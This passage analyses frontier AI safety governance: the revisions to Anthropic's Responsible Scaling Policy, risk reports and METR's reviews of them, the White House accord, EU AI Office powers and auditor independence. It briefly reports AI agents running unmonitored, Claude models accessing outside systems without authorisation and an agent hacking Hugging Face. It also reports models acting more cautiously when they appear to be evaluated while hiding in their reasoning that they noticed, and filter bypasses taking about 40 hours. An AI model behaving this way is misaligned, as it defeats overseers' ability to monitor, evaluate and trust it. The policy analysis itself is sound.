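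Anthropic responded by loosening the rules. The 2024 version allowed six months between full assessments, dropped several numerical testing requirements, and replaced the prespecified tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The policy was therefore moving from fixed rules towards process duties well before 2026.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time and amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but a company that can redefine a safeguard in the month it becomes required is much less constrained than one facing a limit set by somebody else.

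### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps that structure and sets four thresholds.

| A model that can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
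|---|---|---|
| help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or stronger ones | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model would make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against state-level thieves |
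| sabotage important work because people rely on it and give it access | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
| automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor company insiders could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

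The right-hand column lists requirements that Anthropic used to present as its own. Security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for improving security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. It may change them, but says it will try not to weaken a goal only because it failed to reach it. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals. It had launched its planned security research projects and completed an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

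The new system relies mainly on risk reports, which cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each danger, Anthropic must describe the evidence and its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose where its practices departed from the previous report. If it goes ahead partly because competitors' models are already dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve any report that relies heavily on this reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide on all other reports.

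External review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or Trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Separately, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but does not judge whether the results were safe.

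An appendix keeps some commitments to delay. If Anthropic has a model capable of automating research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make such an argument. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

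The later versions show how difficult it is to fix a threshold in words, even for the company that chose it.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the automated research threshold; explicit statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
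| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; revised rules for updates between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Automated research threshold revised again; redactions must be disclosed; fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Version 3.0 defined the automated research threshold as the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic meant the pace. If models normally improved ninefold in a year by its measure, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed level. Anthropic excluded them because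 the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration. The same threshold determines when external review becomes compulsory, so a narrower definition can also postpone the review.

### Karnofsky's case against the old commitments

Karnofsky (2026) gives the fullest defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for it for about a year, so he is defending his own project as well as his employer. He says Anthropic made the change because the old policy was badly designed, not because the company's current models had become dangerous or because it had just given up hope of regulation.

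Karnofsky does credit it with one real success, keeping people from tricking a model into helping with weapons. This required work from many teams with other priorities. Researchers had to build the filters, engineers had to run them cheaply inside the product, and others had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without a public target and an official responsible for meeting it, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

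Some commenters on his post doubted how much had been achieved. One guessed that someone could get past the safeguards on any model with about ten hours' work. Others replied that this critic's example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters were not meant to cover at the time. A researcher who had tested the filters said that his team later got past them on biological weapons too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and that the flaw had since been fixed. Forty hours is a small obstacle for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon, although repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice. The commitment clearly changed what Anthropic did, but its effect on the risk is harder to establish.

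The results on security were more mixed. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent measures against model theft, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against their own most skilled colleagues. More generally, Karnofsky is concerned that people asked to meet a requirement they think is unreasonable will satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

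The main problem was the next level up. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Most people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve this so quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. The security target therefore stopped motivating people, who could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came. He concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

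Karnofsky also thinks the policy made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop training new models. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model fell short, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic acknowledged that these judgements were difficult. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

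The old policy also assumed that a model would cross a recognisable line between safe and dangerous. Karnofsky instead describes a wide "grey zone" where a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model was safe. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused on such inconclusive evidence would look alarmist and persuade nobody.

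Finally, he expects that some competitors would use a pause by Anthropic to overtake it. Version 3.0 gives this as the main reason for the change, arguing that the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and being there also benefits Anthropic commercially.

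Some of these objections are stronger arguments against fixed rules than others. The collective action problem arises because one company bound itself and its competitors did not. A law that bound all of them would largely remove it, and Anthropic says its recommendations would work best if third parties applied them to every relevant developer. The objections about impossible targets and the grey zone would still apply under such a law. But the grey zone is equally a problem for risk reports, because a company that can't tell whether a risk is high or low can't write a conclusive report about it.

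### Lost stakes and lost trust

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably after studying it. Their greatest concern was the loss of the pause commitment. Under that commitment, if Anthropic had released a model without the promised safeguards, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. They doubt that Anthropic would face the same reaction if it disclosed an unacceptable risk in a risk report and justified the release anyway. An actual pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. But they consider the loss limited because they never thought the company was likely to pause.

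One critic who commented on Karnofsky's post took this point further. The critic argued that if the prospect of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement, that is a reason to doubt whether the company can govern itself. Removing the pause only removes the consequence of an honest answer, and the commercial pressure to release the model remains. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, like anyone's reluctance to admit a mistake, and that a flexible policy isn't necessarily more reckless. His reply doesn't fully answer the critic, because Anthropic can now report a high risk with fewer consequences for itself, but the report doesn't commit it to act on that risk.

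Another reader found this gap in the policy's text, which requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks but never requires the chief executive to act on the answer. Version 3.4 does leave the final decision on development and release to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and nothing in it forbids them to proceed after an unfavourable assessment.

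The argument about trust was more bitter. A critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands, and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then amends its privacy policy a week later and shares them. An Anthropic researcher quoted by the critic replied that his earlier comments had only described what the policy said at the time. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important decisions as a result.

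Karnofsky also argues that a policy can be meaningful even if the company can revise it, since this revision took a year of hard work. That difficulty probably does constrain Anthropic internally, but it offers outsiders little protection, because they can't see the internal resistance and have no say in the outcome.

Williams and Freund thought that keeping the old policy and using its escape clause when the time came would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own model added little to the danger. Pausing would have meant falling behind, so they prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and add new duties. Karnofsky adds that teams can't work from two incompatible plans, and that invoking the clause at the last moment would teach other developers to abandon their promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

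Both defences assume that the new duties will be worth something, and Karnofsky concedes that the policy doesn't force Anthropic to write good reports. He relies on competition instead. Outsiders can compare what companies publish, so a careful report from one should embarrass the others into matching it. Williams and Freund are less confident, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest that it could have committed to things fully within its control, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for its most capable models. This is a good suggestion, because such commitments don't depend on competitors or on unsolved technical problems, which was Karnofsky's main complaint about the old ones.

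Williams and Freund also fear that other developers will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, since he doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier company pause significantly and unilaterally. If he is right, Anthropic's argument implies a need for regulation, and Williams and Freund say the company has lobbied for it less than that argument warrants. Anthropic's defenders in the discussion pointed out that it has supported new laws and opposed attempts to block state regulation.

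One commenter pointed out that part of Anthropic's old promise remains in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires that the risk be acceptable. Anthropic has therefore dropped a stopping condition from its own policy but is still subject to one in Europe, where Anthropic itself assesses whether the condition is met.

### What the risk reports have revealed

Anthropic had practised writing a risk report before it changed the policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report alongside a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had worked with Karnofsky on the original idea for such policies in 2023.

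Anthropic published its first full risk report with version 3.0. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that the argument didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR updated its review to cover them. This is how a process duty is supposed to work, although METR was assessing a conclusion that was already published, about models already in use.

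The second report, published in August, was 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post focused on security, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. It also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

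That gap shows weaknesses in both approaches. It must have opened by September 2025, when the old policy was in force and the filters were regarded as its greatest achievement. Neither the fixed commitment nor the first risk report, in February, prevented the gap. The second report made it public six months later and led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment.

Anthropic made other unflattering disclosures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an instance in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. He also covers training that put pressure on models' written reasoning, which can make that reasoning a less reliable sign of what they will do. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have withheld. His reaction supports Karnofsky's claim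 that a company may be franker when a bad finding doesn't automatically halt its work, though we can't know what Anthropic would have disclosed under the old policy.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that Anthropic would probably catch most other problems before they caused a catastrophe. If hidden misalignment affected a model's behaviour everywhere, however, it rates the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

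METR reviewed this section in October, working only from the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

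Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

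Readers of the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and only an outsider with the internal version could correct that impression. Yet Anthropic could have published the report without any external review if it judged that its models were below the automated research threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raised the question of how reliable that judgement is. It drew on much more non-public information than the October review. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under the old policy, a disagreement about whether a model had crossed a threshold could have decided whether Anthropic was allowed to continue, whereas now the two organisations simply publish different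 conclusions.

Anthropic has since made one promise that resembles a fixed rule. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, and too dependent on its permission, to be a real check. Still, Anthropic can keep this promise whatever its competitors do, and the evaluators can say whether it has.

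The October review also implies that Anthropic's assessment may not hold for long. If the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, each more capable model weakens the argument, and Anthropic will have to rely more on the monitoring and alignment work that METR found least convincing. Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's timetable.

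## Who checks a developer's own assessment?

A process duty leaves the developer to judge whether its own model is safe enough. Safety teams, boards, auditors, government testers and regulators can check that judgement, but their independence, access and powers vary widely. A safety team may see a danger early but lack the authority to stop a release, while a regulator with that authority may learn of the danger only after the model is on sale.

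| Checker | Who appoints and pays it | What it can see | Standard it applies | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | The developer | Potentially everything, including unreleased models | The developer's own framework | Managers decide |
| Board committee | The developer | What staff and auditors report to it | The framework and the directors' own judgement | It can press executives to act, or overrule them if it has the power |
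| Outside auditor | Usually the developer | Whatever its contract or the law provides | Usually the developer's own controls or framework | A report, which the developer or a regulator may act on |
| Government testing institute | The government | Models that developers agree to share | Its own tests, with no legal pass mark | Advice to the developer and the government |
| EU AI Office | The EU | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | The AI Act, usually through the Code of Practice | Corrective measures, withdrawal of the model, fines |
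| EU teams inside laboratories (Hungary's proposal) | Presumably the EU | The developer's work as it happens | Still to be settled | Still to be settled |

### Safety teams and boards

A developer's own staff are usually best placed to find a mistake in its risk assessment, because they can examine a model during training and question the people who built it without negotiating access. But they work for managers who want to release the model. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before one of its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Boeing's authorised employees faced similar pressure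 on the 737 MAX, even though they had a formal duty to the aviation regulator.

A board committee lets safety staff raise concerns above their managers. But directors know mostly what employees and auditors choose to tell them. They also owe their duties mainly to the company, so they may weigh a delayed release differently from the people a model could harm.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord to a series of incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without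 authorisation.

The accord calls for four layers of checking:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

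The third layer checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and the developer decides what it intends. If a developer designed a filter to stop nine in ten dangerous requests, and the auditor confirmed that it did, the filter would pass. The auditor would not have to consider whether letting one in ten through was acceptable.

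The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

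These dates work like fixed rules, since anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so some auditors may begin with little to measure the controls against. If they help write the standards in the meantime, they will later be checking their own work.

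Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. State law might provide one. California's SB 53 would require a large developer to follow the four layers if it wrote them into its published safety framework, though the accord does not require it to include them.

The libertarian Cato Institute largely favoured the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One good reason to welcome the accord is that six companies, several of them direct competitors, accepted the same structure without waiting for a divided Congress. Another is that it allows for legislators to turn it into law later, when they could see which parts had worked.

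In Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Wheeler objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had already argued, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), that somebody must make sure laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. An earlier Brookings essay, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, argues that goodwill is unlikely to be enough because, without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, some companies will cut corners to increase their profits and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026), by a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, also treats voluntary commitments as a start and calls for enforceable standards and independent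 oversight.

The record since 2023 supports the critics on this point. That year, seven companies made safety pledges to the Biden administration, and some of the pledges called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three years later, the accord has added board committees and some deadlines, but each company still chooses its auditor and decides how much the auditor examines.

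### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous capabilities. Governments pay their staff, so the two bodies don't depend on developers' fees. Their staff may also have information that private evaluators can't get. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing the most advanced models, which may have new capabilities and less well understood risks.

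Government institutes mostly test models by agreement with developers. The newsletter Superintelligence reports that CAISI has arranged to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that Microsoft has a similar agreement with the British institute. A developer that has agreed to share one model can decline to share the next. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that Anthropic did not give the British institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. Only a few days later, Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith. Even so, an institute that can test only the models it is offered can't assure the public that it has seen the most dangerous ones.

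A legal duty to share information is more dependable, as long as the law stays in force. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists American and European requirements to give governments information before training begins. One of the American requirements came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked the same month the paper appeared.

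Neither institute can prohibit a release. If an institute's tests reveal a serious danger, it can warn the developer and its own government, but someone else has to act on the warning.

### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office has much stronger powers over the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models through the Office, under three articles that build on each other.

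Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. If that information isn't enough, or if officials suspect a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can bring in independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can then request corrective measures, such as better safeguards, or tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

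For example, a developer might report that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and an academic might then present evidence that it does. The Office could demand the original test records and discover that the testers had counted every refusal as proof that the model lacked the knowledge. It could retest the model with better techniques and require stronger filters if the academic was right. No other institution in the table can both investigate for itself and compel a change.

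All this would probably happen after release, because the Act doesn't require developers to get the Office's approval first. A late correction still protects people from then on, unless the developer has already published the model's weights.

The Office also relies on developers to set much of the standard it enforces. Martino Lena explains that the Code of Practice sets the stages at which developers must give an explanation, but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A company can therefore meet the requirements while revealing little. By early December, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how firmly it will use them.

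Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such a team could notice a problem while the developer was still deciding whether to release a model. It could also question the developer's staff, which someone reviewing only documents can't do. But it would need the right expertise to do this, as the case of the American meat inspectors showed.

Hungary's idea also faces a practical obstacle, because most frontier laboratories are outside the EU. They would have to agree to host the teams, or the EU would have to make hosting them a condition of doing business in Europe. EU member states would also have to decide whether a team could halt a release or only report to the AI Office.

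### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Critics of outside audits worry most that the developer pays for them. A developer that dislikes an audit can hire another firm next year, so auditors have a reason to be lenient, and they can be lenient without lying. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to examine only a narrow set of controls and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She criticises the White House accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

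Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that the worry is justified and that regulators can address it. Economists including Esther Duflo studied audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

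The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It also depended on repeating the auditor's measurement to check it. Such a check is possible for a factory chimney and for some AI safeguards, but much harder for a judgement that a model has no hidden goals.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed assigning AI assessors at random. This would need a reasonably large pool of competent firms, because if there were only two or three, each would still depend on the same few clients. Illinois has a simpler rule that bans financial ties between auditors and developers. It prevents the most obvious conflicts of interest but still lets a developer choose a firm with a reputation for being easy to please.

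Desai proposes professional rules for assessors like those for financial auditors. Assessors would disclose their commercial relationships with the developer, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit their work to outside review. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. Her proposals are still sensible, particularly the outside review, given how the Nimrod's independent adviser failed.

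Personal ties, as well as money, can threaten evaluators' independence. Amodei's embedded evaluators could publish their findings, but they would work alongside the staff they were assessing. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, interviewed two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects the evaluators to make friends with the staff and become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

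Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. That access is hard to provide without some risk that auditors will befriend the people they work with. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the risk, although each new team would need time to learn how the laboratory works. Hungary's teams would face the same problem even though the developer wouldn't be paying them.

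The two critics also distrust Anthropic's right to redact reports. Amodei says the company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects disputes over redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but the public can't tell whether it has withheld anything else. METR's review showed that what Anthropic withholds can matter. Sending the complete report to a regulator would solve most of this problem without publishing any secrets.

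### Tests that lag behind the models

An honest auditor still needs methods that work, and Krywko reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Auditors may also see slightly better behaviour from a model than customers would. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory, gave frontier models identical tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. When the person seemed to work for an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average.

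Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models' reasoning no longer shows this, and researchers don't yet know how to solve the problem. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's ordinary work when it has no reason to think anyone is checking. Steinhardt replies that samples can't reveal new problems before they occur. Both are right, and the disagreement matters most for rare dangers, which might not appear in a sample until it is too late.

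People who can audit a developer's work are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work that they don't understand. A developer can usually pay such people more than an auditor or a government can.

Defenders of auditing can answer that much of the work doesn't require a new science. An auditor can check whether a filter covers all the traffic it should, whether every AI agent is monitored and whether staff responded to the last hundred alerts. Such a check might have found the gap in Anthropic's filters sooner. Auditors can also repeat their work as models change. Desai cites a new service, from the American accountants' professional body and the AI certification company AIUC, that combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

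When tests are unreliable, evaluators can choose the more cautious interpretation. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task but declined. This may overstate the model's abilities, but it makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

These answers work better for some risks than for others. An auditor can establish that a safeguard is running without knowing how to measure a model's intentions. But for misalignment that a model might conceal, better auditors can't yet make up for weak tests. An evaluator could assume the worst about every hidden danger, but would then never approve a capable model.

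### Who decides what is safe enough?

Better tests would show how large a risk is, but not whether anyone should accept it. Martino Lena gives another example from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that monitoring was less reliable. It released the model anyway, with the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said that it would not accept any further loss. Someone else could have decided from the same results not to release GPT-6 Astra.

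Developers have a financial reason to accept more risk than the public would. In a hypothetical example, a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The release would bring total benefits of $6 billion, leaving society with an expected net loss of $4 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If it would keep $3 billion of the benefits, its shareholders can expect a net gain of at least $2 billion from releasing the model.

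The example assumes that the developer would have to pay for any harm it caused, up to the limit of what it could afford. Without that liability, the difference would be greater. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks. Liability would bring the developer's interests closer to the public's, but it can't make a company pay more than it has.

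Some critics therefore want the public to decide. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both laboratories and national governments. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) prefer legislation, with representation for civil society and a stronger voice for people who use AI or are affected by it.

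The common objection that ordinary citizens and legislators don't understand the technology well enough is a good reason to leave measurement to experts, but a much weaker reason to let experts choose how much danger other people should face. Voters don't need to know how a reactor works to have a legitimate view on how safe it should be. Speed is a more serious problem, because an assembly that deliberated for months couldn't rule on every release. It could still set general limits for regulators to apply.

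Setting a limit is also harder than demanding one. If two competent teams' estimates of a risk differ a thousandfold, a legal maximum of one in a million per year won't settle whether a model may be released. Martino Lena thinks it is overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers have to make value judgements, such as when to stop testing. Each developer would have to state what it decided at each point and why. The Office could then compare companies and challenge those that were consistently more permissive.

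This would help, because critics can't contest a choice that a company has presented as a technical detail, but it would still leave the choice with the company. A legislature could go further, without setting a number, by deciding which outcomes are unacceptable and who must prove their case when the evidence is unclear.

### What the companies propose

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. Frontier AI is especially vulnerable to it because a few companies have most of the expertise and are now proposing how governments should regulate them. The table draws on the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues and includes Microsoft's newer proposal from December 2026.

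| Company | Who would check its models | Could the checker block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency and independent assessors | Yes, if there were a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Google | A body that the industry funds and the government supervises, plus established audit firms | No discretionary power; developers would certify their own models |
| Meta | The government, using partly trained models and technical staff that companies provide | No; Meta rejects review before release |
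| Microsoft | The company, third parties and government testers | Government tests would be compulsory before release at the frontier |
| OpenAI | CAISI and independent auditors | Left open |

Under Google's plan, the industry would pay for the body that oversees it, which creates an obvious risk of capture. At first, the annual audits would mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process. Audit firms could manage this given the state of the tests, but a company with weak standards could pass, as it could in Illinois.

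Meta's offer would give officials an early look at new models, which few other proposals do. But if the government relied on Meta's own engineers to explain the models, it might come to share their view of the risk. Meta also argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month, so it is offering officials information without accepting that they should have any power to act on it.

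Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

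Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, makes the best argument for this approach. Binding rules for the whole industry would remove the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic gave as its main reason for dropping its old commitments. Competitors also understand the technology and have a reason to report each other's cheating. But they share an interest in rules that are cheap for all of them, or that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The government would therefore need the power to reject the industry's rules and enough expertise to know when it should.

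Anthropic asks for the strongest regulator, one that could block Anthropic's own releases. This makes regulatory capture less likely in one respect, since a captured agency is more useful to a company if it can't block anything. But strict rules can protect established developers from newcomers, and a company that helps design the tests will be better prepared to pass them. Some competitors have objected to the large developers' calls for regulation.

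Governments can't avoid relying on companies' knowledge, and a company's support doesn't necessarily make a rule bad. Microsoft reasonably suggests that governments build on industry practice but keep authority over the requirements. Funding can follow the same principle. New York's new AI office will also be funded by large developers, but the law obliges them to pay, so a company can't withhold its share because it dislikes a finding.

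## Do companies carry out their safety plans or only document them?

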